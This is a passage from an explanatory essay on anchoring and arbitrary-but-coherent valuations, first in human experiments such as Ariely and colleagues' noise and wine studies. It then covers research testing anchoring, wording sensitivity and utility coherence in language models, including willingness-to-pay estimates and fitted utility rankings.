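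We can test the theory by asking her another question about the giraffe. If the small number made her picture a smaller giraffe, it should affect her answer on any scale, but if it only distorted the scale of pounds, it should affect only answers in pounds. Frederick and Mochon found that anchors influenced later judgments on the same scale but usually not on a different one. They also found that an anchor influenced estimates of a camera's price about equally whether people had compared it with the price of the camera or with the price of a GPS device. This suggests that the effect comes mostly from the number itself rather than from what people think about the camera while making the comparison.

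*Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) calls scale distortion one of the two leading theories of anchoring, but there is evidence against it. Harris and Speekenbrink found in *Semantic cross-scale numerical anchoring* that an anchor can sometimes influence a judgment on a different scale. Another problem is that the distortion should be brief, because the next number someone considers on the same scale should distort it again.

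Bahník (2021), in *Anchoring without scale distortion*, tested this with 512 people in Prague. They compared the size of each of thirteen objects, such as the Eiffel Tower and the longest ship, with a random number of meters from a simulated slot machine. After all the comparisons, they estimated the size of each object in the same order, so twelve other questions in meters came between each anchor and its estimate. The anchors still had a strong effect. Estimates were 234 meters higher on average for an anchor of 1,000 than for an anchor of 1. The answer people had given immediately before, which should have distorted the scale most, had little influence.

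Bahník cautions that valuations may work differently, because people may construct a value when they first consider a price and recall it later. But the evidence on prices doesn't fit a brief distortion either. Yoon and Fong's random prices still affected valuations after eight weeks. In Experiment 5, a lower first anchor led students to ask for less for the third sound, even though they had just considered 90 cents for it and the other students had just considered 10 cents.

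Those students behaved more like Stevens's listeners, who settle on a range of numbers early and stay with it. In this form, the scale view comes close to imprinting, since in both a first answer affects later ones. But under imprinting, people start with no definite valuation of the noise, while under the scale view they already know how much they dislike it and lack only a rate for converting that dislike into cents.

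### One multiplier for every price

The scale view can be written as a formula:

> price = k × u(x)

Here u(x) is how much a person likes or dislikes x, and k is the amount of money she assigns to one unit of liking or disliking. The anchor changes k and leaves u alone. For any two things x and y,

> price of x ÷ price of y = u(x) ÷ u(y)

because k cancels out. The anchor should therefore never change the ratio between two prices. The unit of u is itself a matter of convention. Doubling every u and halving k gives the same prices, so a list of prices can show that someone dislikes one sound twice as much as another, but never how strongly she dislikes either.

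In Experiment 2, the ratios between each person's prices for different durations did not differ significantly by anchor, as the formula predicts. The average prices over all groups are close to what the formula gives if u is the square root of the duration. With k at 9 cents, it gives about 28, 49 and 70 cents for sounds of 10, 30 and 60 seconds, and people asked for 28.35, 48.69 and 66.25. If u is the square root in every group, k is about 7.3 cents after the low anchor, 8.0 without an anchor and 10.9 after the high one. Many other curves would fit three points about as well, but this one illustrates how an anchor could change only k, the price of a unit.

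In Experiments 2 and 3, Ariely and colleagues also found that the anchor's effect in money depended somewhat on the length of the sound (p = 0.017 in Experiment 3). This would be expected if the anchor multiplied every price by the same factor, since that adds more cents to a large price than to a small one. If the anchor had added a fixed sum to every price, its effect would have been the same for all durations.

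The formula fits other results less well. In Experiment 4's auction, the ratio between the average bids for 60 and 10 seconds was 2.8 under the low anchor and 4.5 under the high one, and in Experiment 3 the ratios depended on which sound came first. Giving each group its own fixed k can't produce either difference.

The six products in Experiment 1 provide another test, because one person should apply the same k to all of them. Yet high digits raised the prices of the wines and computer accessories by a larger factor than those of the book and the chocolates. The groups were small, so chance could easily account for much of this difference. A separate k for each kind of product could also account for it, but then the formula would no longer predict how a student's price for wine relates to her price for chocolates.

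A weaker formula fits all these results:

> price = f(u(x))

The anchor can now change f in any way that still gives a higher price to whatever has a higher u. Only the order of the prices then has to stay the same, and outside Experiment 2, the 2003 data clearly support only a stable order. The weaker formula also predicts much less, because any consistently ordered set of prices would satisfy it, whatever the anchor had done to the ratios.

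### Ranking annoyances and choosing a finger vise

Prices alone can't show whether an anchor changed u or k. If every price doubles, people may dislike the noise twice as much, or they may want twice as much money for the same dislike. A question about the noise that doesn't involve a price can distinguish the two.

Ariely and colleagues asked such a question at the end of Experiment 3. The 90 students ranked eleven events by how annoying they were. Missing a bus by a few seconds came first with an average rank of 4.3, and running out of toothpaste at night came last with 8.1. Five minutes of the noise came second with 5.1, just ahead of discovering they had bought spoiled milk. Other events ranked close to the noise, so even a moderate change in how much students disliked it could have changed its place. Its rank did not differ significantly between students with low and high anchors (p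 = 0.25).

The correlation between the anchor and the rank was −0.096. Rank 1 went to the most annoying event, so students with higher anchors tended to rank the noise as slightly more annoying, as one would expect if the anchor had affected their dislike. With 90 students, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.30 to 0.11. The anchor's effect on prices corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5, so an equally strong effect on the rankings is unlikely, but an effect half as strong would be compatible with the data. A single rank is also less precise than the average of three prices, which makes a real effect harder to detect.

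At the end of Experiment 5, each of the 44 students put a finger in a vise, which the experimenter tightened until it began to hurt and then by one more millimeter. The students then heard their first sound again, answered the hypothetical question about it again, and chose between 30 seconds of the sound and 30 seconds in the vise. Of those who had started with an anchor of 10 cents, 72 percent chose the sound, compared with 64 percent of those who had started with 90 cents (p = 0.52).

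If the students were split evenly, this is a difference of 16 people against 14. It is again in the direction we would expect if the anchor had affected their dislike, since the group that asked for less money also chose the sound more often. The confidence interval runs from about 18 percentage points in the opposite direction to 36 points in this one. An experiment of this size could reliably detect only differences of about 40 points or more, so it provides very little evidence about whether the anchor changed the students' attitude.

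The scale view predicts both results, but they don't count against imprinting. Ariely and colleagues concluded that people may keep their choices consistent only within a narrow range. A student who has priced the average wine at 25 dollars will price the better wine above that, but the first price may have no effect on whether she would swap the better wine for something else. On that reading, the anchor created only a monetary value for the noise.

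### A drink in place of dollars

Ariely and colleagues rejected the comparison with loudness. They argue that listeners come to the laboratory with no idea what 100 points of loudness are, but anyone who shops should know which everyday treats a dollar can buy. If they had asked people to rate the noise's unpleasantness in points, an arbitrary level would have been predictable and uninteresting. An arbitrary level in dollars means that people don't know how the noise compares with the other things money buys.

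This reply identifies a real difference. A listener who calls a tone 160 instead of 20 loses nothing, whereas the students who had considered 50 cents for the scream turned down payments that others accepted, and so earned less. Nearly all the evidence that Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade present comes from hypothetical questions about public issues, a setting they admit favors their view. But even if people know what a dollar is worth, they may not use that knowledge when they price a noise. For example, a student can know that a dollar buys a snack without ever asking herself whether she would sit through the scream for a snack.

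In Experiment 6, Ariely and colleagues left money out. At Berkeley, 59 people tasted a mixture of equal parts Gatorade and vinegar and heard the noise from the earlier experiments. Half of them then said whether they would hypothetically prefer a medium-sized drink of the mixture or one minute of the noise, and the other half answered the same question for three minutes. Next they saw bottles of 1, 2 and 4 ounces. For each bottle, and for each duration on a list from 10 seconds to 8 minutes, they marked whether they would rather drink the mixture or hear the noise. The experimenter picked one line at random and carried out the choice.

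After the one-minute question, people accepted up to 82 seconds of noise on average to avoid the drink. After the three-minute question, they accepted up to 162 seconds. That gives

> anchoring index = (162 − 82) ÷ (180 − 60) = 0.67

which is higher than the 0.49 for money in Experiment 2. People also accepted more noise to avoid a larger drink. So the level was arbitrary and the answers were orderly, although Ariely and colleagues did not test whether the ratios between drink sizes were the same in both groups.

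The experiment shows that coherent arbitrariness doesn't depend on money. The anchor also changed which of two unpleasant experiences people chose, not just how they reported an attitude. Someone at the average of the first group would choose the drink over two minutes of noise, while someone at the average of the second would choose the noise. Experiment 5, which used the vise, did not show this effect. The two experiments needn't conflict, though, because the anchoring question in Experiment 6 was itself a choice between the drink and the noise, while in Experiment 5 it was about money.

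A defender of the scale view can answer that seconds are a scale too. Anchors affect guesses of a redwood's height in feet, even though a foot, like a second, has a fixed length. A person who has tasted the drink and heard a sample of the noise must still judge how bad two minutes of it would be, and two minutes may seem shorter after she has thought about three minutes than after she has thought about one. The anchor could then change which line she marks on the list without changing how much she dislikes the drink or any moment of the noise.

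If this defense is right and people lack a fixed rate for trading noise against seconds as well as cents, the problem is not specific to money. They may know which of two noises is worse, and perhaps by how much, without a settled view of how much of anything else they would put up with to avoid one. Economists use "preference" to mean such exchange rates, so by their definition the preference would be arbitrary even if the dislike is firm.

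An experiment without a list of durations could show whether the anchor distorted people's sense of the seconds or changed their willingness to trade. After the anchoring question, the noise would start, and participants could stop it at any moment by drinking from the bottle on the table. If those who had considered three minutes still waited longer to drink, the reason could not be that they misjudged how long "120 seconds" on a list would last.

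## Whether irrelevant numbers and wording set the level of a language model's valuations

To test whether an irrelevant number sets the level of a language model's valuations, an experimenter can put a number in the prompt and ask for a list of prices, then repeat the request in a fresh context with a different number. The model has no record of the first list, so it can't adjust the second to match.

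Two such lists show that the level of the valuations is arbitrary if the goods and the question are the same, the change in the prompt gives no information about the goods, and all the prices move. If only the price of the rare wine rises, the number may have affected how the model treats that wine without changing the level of its valuations.

The experimenter also has to rule out random variation. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the program usually draws its answer at random from those probabilities. A model asked ten times for the price of the same bottle might answer 20 dollars six times and 25 dollars four times. A systematic shift changes the probabilities, for instance by making 25 dollars the usual answer whenever the prompt contains a high number. To detect such a shift, researchers must sample each prompt many times.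 They can also read the probabilities directly if the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

Repeating a single prompt can't reveal a systematic shift, because the probabilities of a model's answers don't change unless the text does. A model that outputs 20 dollars a thousand times in a row might still output 40 if the prompt contained a different number.

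### Anchors in questions of fact and judgment

Most anchoring studies on language models use questions about facts or judgments instead of prices. *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o questions with either a high or a low hint. Only 11 of 162 differences between the high-hint and low-hint answers ran against the hints, compared with about half expected if the hints had no effect. But following a hint can be sensible, because it is a suggestion about the answer.

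*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) calculated an anchoring index for models including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. Most scored within or above the range taken as usual for people, 0.4 to 0.6. Models trained to reason at length before answering had the lowest scores but were still anchored.

Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, gave small Qwen and Llama models multiple-choice questions in which one option was correct and another matched the anchor. They then looked for the connections inside each network that shifted the model's preference between the two options. Mostly the same connections mattered for low and high anchors, which suggests that a model handles both in a similar way. The connections overlapped less reliably between a base model and the version trained further to follow instructions,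 so this further training seems to change which connections matter most.

A single index can be misleading, though. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, ran 2,430 versions of an anchoring experiment, varying factors such as the model family, the instructions, the question, the distance of the anchor and the treatment of extreme answers. The index ranged from strongly negative, which means that answers moved away from the anchor, to strongly positive. A researcher could pick three models from different developers, report consistent human-like anchoring in all of them, and leave out many more analyses that would support a different conclusion. Such selective reporting is far easier with models than with students because each extra version costs only a few cents.

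Vaccaro's result means that an anchoring index of 0.5 from one prompt shouldn't be read as a fixed property of the model. It doesn't show that anchoring in models is an illusion, since a real effect can depend on the model and the wording.

### Whether reasoning or a reminder reduces the effect

If anchoring comes from answering too quickly, more reasoning should reduce it. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested this with seven models from four families, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1. The models made managerial decisions on a 7- or 11-point scale in 30 short scenarios, five for each of six biases. Each scenario came with and without the biasing element, and each model answered every version ten times at each setting, for 12,350 calls in total.

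Of the six biases, only anchoring went in the same direction as in humans, and the effect was large (d = 1.89). The score is the shift as a share of the answer scale, not an anchoring index, so it can't be compared directly with the index of 0.49 for the noise at MIT.

More reasoning didn't reliably reduce bias in any of the models. This seems to conflict with the 2025 finding that reasoning models are the least anchored, but that study compared different models, which differ in much besides reasoning. For Claude and GPT-5.1, Kraishan switched reasoning on and off within the same model. But the models never reasoned for very long. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens whether it was allowed 1,024 or 8,192, and Claude averaged at most 620. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about the effect of several pages of reasoning.

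A one-line instruction to restate every number in the prompt before answering seemed to work better. When Kraishan gave models this instruction, anchoring fell in all five anchoring scenarios (p = 0.057). Even if the instruction had no effect, all five would move in the same direction about one time in sixteen, so the result is promising but needs testing in more scenarios. The instruction didn't tell the models that a number was irrelevant, so it doesn't test the kind of warning that failed to help people.

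In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025), one model sells to another and opens with an anchor price. Buyers with different assigned personalities did not differ significantly in how much the anchor cost them. However, an opening price gives the buyer information about what the seller hopes to get, so a buyer that responds to it may simply be bargaining.

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the social security experiment on language models, although one may exist. The closest evidence on whether irrelevant details can change a model's valuations comes from a study that varied the wording and formatting of the question.

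### How to get a price out of choices

Mohammadi (2024), in *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*, offered models pairs of flights, hotels or smartphones and worked out from their choices what they would pay, without ever asking them to name a price. The paper first appeared on 29 March 2024. The latest version is undated, but it sets the date in one model's template to 29 September 2026, so it is probably from then or later.

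In one question, flight A costs 200 dollars and takes five hours, while flight B costs 350 dollars and takes two. The model must answer with a single letter. Each flight can have either price and either travel time, which makes 16 questions. There are also 16 questions about hotels and 16 about phones. Mohammadi tested four models with published weights: Google's Gemma 4 12B and 31B, Meta's Muse Glimmer, and Qwen 3.8 27B. Mohammadi read the probabilities of "A" and "B" directly, so none of the results depend on random sampling.

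It then takes the log-odds of A, which is the logarithm of the probability of A divided by the probability of B, and fits this formula to the 16 questions:

> log-odds of A = α + β(price) × (price of A − price of B) + β(time) × (time of A − time of B)

Each β shows how much the model's leaning toward A changes with an extra dollar or an extra hour. Both should be negative. WTP for an hour saved is the ratio between them:

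> WTP per hour = β(time) ÷ β(price)

Suppose an extra dollar lowers the log-odds by 0.02 and an extra hour lowers them by 1.2. The model's WTP is then 1.2/0.02, or 60 dollars per hour. Mohammadi reports this ratio only if the price coefficient is negative and at least twice its standard error in absolute value, since dividing by a number close to zero would give meaningless prices.

The formula separates a changed valuation from other changes in the model's choices. If a new wording makes the model choose the option labeled A more often regardless of the flights, only α changes. If the wording makes the model's choices less random overall, both coefficients grow by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. WTP changes only if the wording changes the weight of time relative to money.

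### How far wording moves the price

For the flights, Mohammadi prepared ten edits that leave the choice unchanged. Four change words, such as "is priced at" for "costs", and six change only the formatting, such as a semicolon in place of a comma. The edits can be combined in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, giving 1,024 versions of the questionnaire, each with its own WTP. Hotels and phones each have eleven edits and 2,048 versions. The table shows WTP in dollars for the original wording, with the lowest and highest values across all versions in brackets.

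| Model | Flights, per hour saved | Hotels, per mile closer | Phones, per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 54.59 (49.78–64.54) | 16.27 (15.04–21.04) | 0.81 (0.61–0.92) |
| Muse Glimmer | 60.85 (46.95–85.52) | 12.05 (11.45–29.47) | 0.98 (0.59–1.64) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.94 (44.09–56.51) | 16.86 (14.87–20.70) | 0.68 (0.52–0.95) |
| Gemma 4 12B | 50.83 (45.24–59.78) | 15.00 (12.80–24.42) | 0.81 (0.63–1.02) |

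Muse Glimmer's highest price is 1.8 times its lowest for flights, 2.6 times for hotels and 2.8 times for phones. For the other models, the ratio is between 1.3 and 1.9. Changing only the formatting can move Muse Glimmer's price for an hour from about 55 to 86 dollars.

The largest of these factors are close to the tripling at MIT, but they compare the two most extreme versions out of a thousand or more, whereas the MIT figure compares group averages. The usual effect is much smaller. Across the 64 combinations of formatting edits for flights, the standard deviation was about 10 dollars for Muse Glimmer and about 2 dollars or less for the other models. In 185 of the 2,048 phone versions, Muse Glimmer's choices didn't depend clearly enough on price to give a WTP.

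Part of the level may come from the numbers in the questions. The two flight prices differ by 150 dollars and the two travel times by three hours, which is 50 dollars per hour. The same division gives 15 dollars per mile for the hotels and 0.78 dollars per gigabyte for the phones. All twelve estimates for the original wording are within about 25% of these values. This would happen if "cheaper" and "faster" had roughly equal weight in the models' choices and the size of each difference had little effect. Doubling the price difference would then roughly double the estimated WTP, and the researcher's choice of prices would affect the level far more than using a semicolon does. Mohammadi points out that the arithmetic doesn't force the estimates to match these values. The study can't test this explanation because it kept the differences fixed.

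Individual choices changed more visibly than WTP. Adding four invisible characters after the question raised Muse Glimmer's probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 0.438 to 0.531, making it the more likely choice. Adding five blank lines lowered Gemma 4 12B's probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 0.915 to 0.593. The faster flight in this question costs 50 dollars more per hour saved. This is close to what the models seem willing to pay, which may be why small changes to the prompt had such a large effect. When one flight was better in one respect and no worse in the other, all four models chose it every time, with a probability above 0.9.

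Mohammadi also compared the ten edits with a $150 change in the price of flight A. The comparison used Shapley values, which average each change's effect over every possible order of making the changes. For Qwen and Muse Glimmer, the edits had a larger combined effect than the price change on half of the 16 questions. For the two Gemma models, the price change had the larger effect on three quarters of the questions.

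The effect of one edit also depends on the others. With the original wording, adding "only" before the lower price made Muse Glimmer more likely to choose that flight, as it should if the word makes the price look cheaper. But across all 1,024 versions, "only" raised the probability in 347, lowered it in 429 and made no difference in 248, so a researcher who tested one wording could have reported either effect.

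Mohammadi also divided the credit for each answer among the words of the prompt, by adding them one at a time to a text in which underscores replaced the missing words. In the flight questions, the median share for the prices and travel times together ranged from 8.6 percent for Muse Glimmer to 37.7 percent for Gemma 4 31B. These shares are less worrying than they sound, because the prices and times are only four of the 49 pieces of the prompt and would get 8.2 percent if all pieces counted equally. For Qwen, the share rose from 19.1 to 64.7 percent when Mohammadi treated all the other words as one piece. The WTP figures are easier to interpret because they come only from questions that someone might really ask.

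These figures show that changes irrelevant to a flight can alter how a model trades time for money. They don't quite show an arbitrary level in the sense of the 2003 experiments, because Mohammadi gives separate ranges for flights, hotels and phones. Those ranges don't show whether a wording that makes the model value an hour more also makes it value a mile and a gigabyte more. If it doesn't, the wording changes individual prices and there is no common level.

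### The number as information

If someone reran the social security experiment on a model and the prices it gave rose with the digits, the model might be treating the digits as information about the goods. People rarely mention a number for no reason, and models learn from what people write. For example, when a user asks whether a bottle of wine is worth 60 dollars, that figure is usually a reasonable clue to its price.

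A number from the user also carries some authority. *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations* (2026) distinguishes anchoring from deference to a confident source, since either could lead a model to repeat a price its user suggests. A model that defers might give its own price if nobody had proposed one.

Researchers can make the number obviously meaningless. *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?* (2023) had GPT-3.5 think of a random number, between 10 and 20 or between 100 and 200, before it estimated how many books a man had at home. The range is still a clue, because the researcher chose it. A better test would present the same number as a random draw in one context and as the price another buyer paid in another. In pooled human studies, random numbers correlated with valuations about half as strongly as numbers related to the good did. If a model's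 prices respond to the number only when it is another buyer's price, the model is using information, and the level isn't arbitrary.

### A famous result repeated from memory

Accounts of the MIT experiment are common in books and articles, so a model's training data probably include many of them. A prompt with social security digits, a cordless trackball and a bottle of Côtes du Rhône might lead the model to reproduce the published pattern, including the sensible order of the prices. In that case, the researcher would be measuring the model's recall of the literature.

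Recognition can also hide an effect, because a model that has read that anchoring is a mistake may correct for it in a famous example and still be anchored in an ordinary conversation. Overcorrection might explain why four of the six biases in Kraishan's study leaned in the opposite direction from people's, though the study doesn't test this.

Unfamiliar material helps when a model may remember the usual answers or the original experiment. *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (2023) asked GPT-3 to estimate the length of sequences instead of using the usual questions, whose answers the model could easily recall. A pricing test could use invented goods and take the irrelevant number from something like a delivery code. If the effect appears with the original goods and digits but not with the new ones, memory is the likely cause.

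### An answer on behalf of an imagined shopper

A model doesn't drink wine or have money of its own. When someone asks for the most it would pay, it may predict what a typical shopper would say. Higher anchors tend to raise the amounts shoppers state, so they would tend to raise an accurate prediction too. The shift would then reflect what the model has learned about people rather than its own valuations, if it has any.

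Mohammadi's results show that a model's choices and valuations can depend heavily on whom it speaks for. The instruction "You are a consumer" lowered Gemma 4 12B's probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 0.915 to 0.562, though its WTP hardly changed, from 50.83 to 52.42 dollars per hour. A description of a budget-conscious consumer who compares prices cut its WTP to 24.83, and brought all four models below the lowest WTP that any rewording had produced. This isn't arbitrary, since a person on a budget should pay less to save an hour. But it means that without a description, the model has to assume what kind of customer it speaks for, and a change in wording might affect its answers by suggesting a different one.

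To check this, an experimenter could ask the model in one context what a typical shopper would pay, and in another what the model itself would pay from a fixed budget that it needs for a task. If the irrelevant number affects only the shopper's price, the model is probably predicting human anchoring. If it affects both prices, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may still be predicting what a person would pay when it gives its own price.

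### A rerun that could tell them apart

The three comparisons fit into one experiment, since a model can answer every combination in a fresh context.

| Explanation | What to vary | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The number is information | Present it as a random draw or as another buyer's payment | Only the buyer's payment moves prices |
| The model recalls the experiment | Use the original goods and digits or new ones | Only the original version moves prices |
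| The model imagines a shopper | Ask for a typical shopper's price or for the model's own purchase | Only the shopper's price moves |

If a model's prices still move when the number is random, the goods are new and the model is buying for itself, the most plausible explanation is that the level of its valuations is arbitrary.

Mohammadi's findings add a complication that human experiments don't have. Changing 12 to 87 in a prompt also changes its tokens, and almost any change of tokens can move a model's answer a little. Two anchors might therefore produce different prices for reasons unrelated to their size. The experimenter should use many numbers from 00 to 99 and see whether prices rise steadily with them, as Ariely and colleagues did with their students. She should repeat this in several wordings, so the result doesn't depend on one, and settle the wordings and the analysis in advance,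 as Vaccaro recommends. Each context also needs prices for several goods, because one bottle's price can't show whether prices across the whole list have moved.

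## Whether a language model's valuations keep an orderly structure

Nobody knows what a cleaner river is worth to a household, so nobody can mark a model's answer to that question right or wrong. Economists who run contingent valuation surveys have the same problem with people, so they check how answers change with the question. Fewer people should agree to pay as the cost goes up, and people should offer at least as much for a large improvement as for a smaller one it includes. Answers can pass these tests of structure at almost any overall level of payment.

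In *Validity Without Ground Truth*, Alexander and Kling (2026) ran such tests on six models in September 2026. They used the text of a water-quality survey that Vossler and colleagues had given to American households. Each model had to advise a family of four on whether to vote for a policy that would cost them a set amount in tax every year for five years. It could reason first but had to finish with a yes or a no. There were nine policies, three household incomes and ten tax amounts from $20 to $3,000, and each model answered every combination ten times, for a total of 16,200 votes across the six models. Every vote was independent, so no model could match its answers to its earlier votes.

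The models were given the role of adviser rather than respondent because this makes a failure easier to interpret. An adviser who recommends offering less money for more of a good has made a mistake, while a person who makes that offer may have lost track of the details.

### Yes at any price

At an income of 75,000 dollars, Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes in all 600 votes on policies for a single watershed (the land that drains into one river system), even when the tax was 3,000 dollars a year. GPT-4o mini still voted yes 87 percent of the time at that price. Two newer models responded clearly to cost. At 3,000 dollars, the share of yes votes fell to zero for Claude Sonnet 5 and to 8 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o were in between, responding to the tax when the watershed was somewhere else but voting yes almost regardless of price on policies for the household's own watershed.

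Haiku's votes don't reveal a WTP, but they also don't show that it places unlimited value on clean water. In an earlier round, Alexander and Kling asked the four older models for the highest tax a household should accept. Haiku's median answers ranged from 575 to 1,650 dollars and GPT-4o mini's from 400 to 1,200, for a household with a higher income. A household that should pay at most 1,650 dollars shouldn't vote for a tax of 3,000. The models may lean toward "yes" in this format. So far, Alexander and Kling have only used prompts that list "No" first.

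### More for more

For the other tests, Alexander and Kling defined a model's WTP as the lowest tax at which fewer than half of its votes were yes. The survey grades water from Level 1, its natural state, to Level 6. A policy that brings every area up to at least Level 2 does everything that a Level 3 policy does and more, so it should be worth at least as much. Only one comparison went the wrong way, for Haiku at the lowest income, and the difference was small enough to be chance. WTP should also be lower for a watershed that doesn't contain the household's home, and it was lower in all 33 comparisons that Alexander and Kling could score.

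Enlarging the area was a harder test. The full study region included the local watershed and was about 25 times as large. Sonnet 5 and Terra never valued the region below the local watershed in a scored comparison, but Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o did so in five of eight. In those cases, they would advise a family to pay less for its own river and all the surrounding ones than for its own river alone.

These pass rates look somewhat better than they should because no tax exceeded 3,000 dollars. If a model voted yes up to that limit for the policy that was supposed to be worth more, it could hardly fail the comparison. When both policies reached the limit, the comparison could not be scored.

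The next table compares Sonnet 5 with the people who took the original survey. The estimates come from a curve fitted to all the votes and are in dollars per year at an income of $75,000.

| Policy | Sonnet 5 | Households | Sonnet 5 ÷ households |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own watershed, one level better | 1,155 | 316 | 3.7 |
| Own watershed, at least Level 2 | 1,808 | 492 | 3.7 |
| Own watershed, at least Level 3 | 1,220 | 217 | 5.6 |
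| Other watershed, one level better | 462 | 165 | 2.8 |
| Other watershed, at least Level 2 | 651 | 225 | 2.9 |
| Other watershed, at least Level 3 | 485 | 95 | 5.1 |
| Full region, one level better | 1,463 | 300 | 4.9 |
| Full region, at least Level 2 | 1,753 | 463 | 3.8 |
| Full region, at least Level 3 | 1,058 | 207 | 5.1 |

Sonnet 5 ranked the nine policies in an order similar to the households' (the rank correlation is 0.87), but its prices were about four times as high. The ratios between policies' prices match less well than the order does. The last column ranges from 2.8 to 5.6, whereas it would be constant if the two price lists differed only by a multiplier.

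A high level isn't necessarily arbitrary, since nothing irrelevant varied between these votes. The earlier round gives more reason to suspect arbitrariness. When Haiku and GPT-4o could reason before naming a maximum tax, their answers were 2.8 and 2.3 times as high as when they had to give only an amount. Reasoning isn't an irrelevant number, but it doesn't change how clean the river would be. Alexander and Kling don't report whether the nine amounts stayed in the same order when they rose.

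They also warn that a model could pass every test by using a rule of thumb, such as taking a fixed share of income and reducing it with distance. Under a fixed share, willingness to pay would rise in proportion to income. For the two newest models, it rose at least that fast between incomes of $35,000 and $75,000, and in some cases about twice as fast. In human surveys, it usually rises much more slowly than income. The models' rule would therefore have to be more complicated than a fixed share, but the tests can't rule out such a rule.

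### Fitting utilities to choices

Another way to look for structure is to have a model choose between many pairs of outcomes and see whether a single ranking explains its choices. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) did this with 23 models and 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question several times, usually ten, and presented each pair in both orders.

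They then gave every outcome an average utility μ and a spread σ, which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that the model picks x over y is

> P(x over y) = Φ((μ of x − μ of y) ÷ √(σ² of x + σ² of y))

where Φ converts a number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50 percent and 1 becoming 84 percent. In an invented example, a horse has a μ of 1 and a σ of 0.6, and a kayak has a μ of 0 and a σ of 0.8. The square root is then 1, so the model should pick the horse 84 percent of the time. A computer searches for the values that best fit the observed choices, and the researchers check how well these values predict choices left out of the fit.

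The predictions were more accurate for more capable models. Cycles, in which a model picks A over B, B over C and C over A, also became rarer, and made up less than 1 percent of sampled triples for the largest models. Random choices would produce cycles in 25 percent of triples. The utilities also predicted some answers to open questions. When Mazeika and colleagues asked, for example, which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility over 60 percent of the time.

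The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed much the same when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, changed the option labels or put long software logs before the question. But these checks don't measure the overall level of a model's valuations, because adding 5 to every μ, or doubling every μ and σ, leaves every predicted choice unchanged. If an anchor tripled all of a model's prices but did not change its choices between goods, the fitted utilities would be the same.

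### Ten American lives for one Japanese life

Some outcomes came in quantities, such as the number of lives saved in a country. For each kind, Mazeika and colleagues fitted the curve

> utility of N units = a × ln(N) + b

and worked out which quantities had equal utility. By this method, GPT-4o valued about ten American lives as much as one Japanese life, and about ten Christian lives as much as one atheist's.

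Such rates depend heavily on *a*, which measures how much the model responds to the number of lives. If two countries have the same *a*, one life in the first is worth e^((*b*₁ − *b*₂)/*a*) lives in the second. If the difference in *b* were 0.46, one life in the favored country would be worth 1.6 in the other with an *a* of 1, but ten with an *a* of 0.2. A model that barely distinguishes one life from ten, as survey respondents barely distinguished one lake from many, can therefore produce a shocking exchange rate from a slight preference between countries. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities in the same way and checked that they rose with the number saved, but it used rank correlations, which would be perfect even if the rise were tiny.

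Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the ranking of countries came from forcing the model to choose. They asked GPT-4o to compare every pair of the 11 countries on a five-point scale with "No preference" as the midpoint, and it chose the midpoint in every comparison. When they removed the midpoint, the model again favored some countries over others. They conclude that such answers are "largely constructed responses to specific elicitation paradigms".

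However, forced answers from a truly indifferent model should split evenly once researchers average over both orders of the options. Mazeika and colleagues found that in close cases GPT-4o tended to pick "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to pick "B", whatever the options were. They read this as a way to express indifference, and averaging over both orders turns such answers into a 50–50 split. A leaning that remains after averaging is systematic, though it may be slight. The model may also say "No preference" because it was trained to say so about human lives. Khan and colleagues compared average ratings and did not recompute the exchange rates, so their results show that the ranking depends on the answer format but do not show how large the underlying leaning is.

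Their other experiments give more reason for caution. Reversing the order of the answer scale, or asking for the text of an answer instead of its number, often shifted five models' survey answers by more than the typical difference between countries. The order of the options can also affect which features influence a model's choice. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), a room's view had no statistically significant effect on GPT-4o's choices until the researchers swapped the two options.

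Neutral answers can also make a model's values look more or less orderly, depending on where researchers allow them. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compared how models rank values in the abstract with the ranking implied by their choices in concrete scenarios. The two rankings agreed much better when models could be neutral about the abstract values, because that removed weak preferences from the comparison. When models could also be neutral in the scenarios, many kept answering "Depends" or "Equal Preference", and agreement fell to around zero or below.

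### Later reruns

The choice between a kayak and a fall in global poverty was hypothetical. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models begin the task they chose, such as answering one of two questions or starting one of two work assignments. Cycles again became rarer as models became more capable, so the earlier trend doesn't depend on the choices being hypothetical. Different models also ranked the types of question in a similar order, with a median correlation of 0.79. Several models had a large bias toward the option in one position, and the researchers removed this bias statistically. However, Wang and colleagues cite a study by Yamin and colleagues that found only moderate coherence in models' choices.

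Some of the remaining cycles are hard to explain as noise around a single ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven models with published weights to compare jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, and people whom a runaway car might kill. No single ranking can produce the choices of GPT-OSS 20B, which sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favored sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

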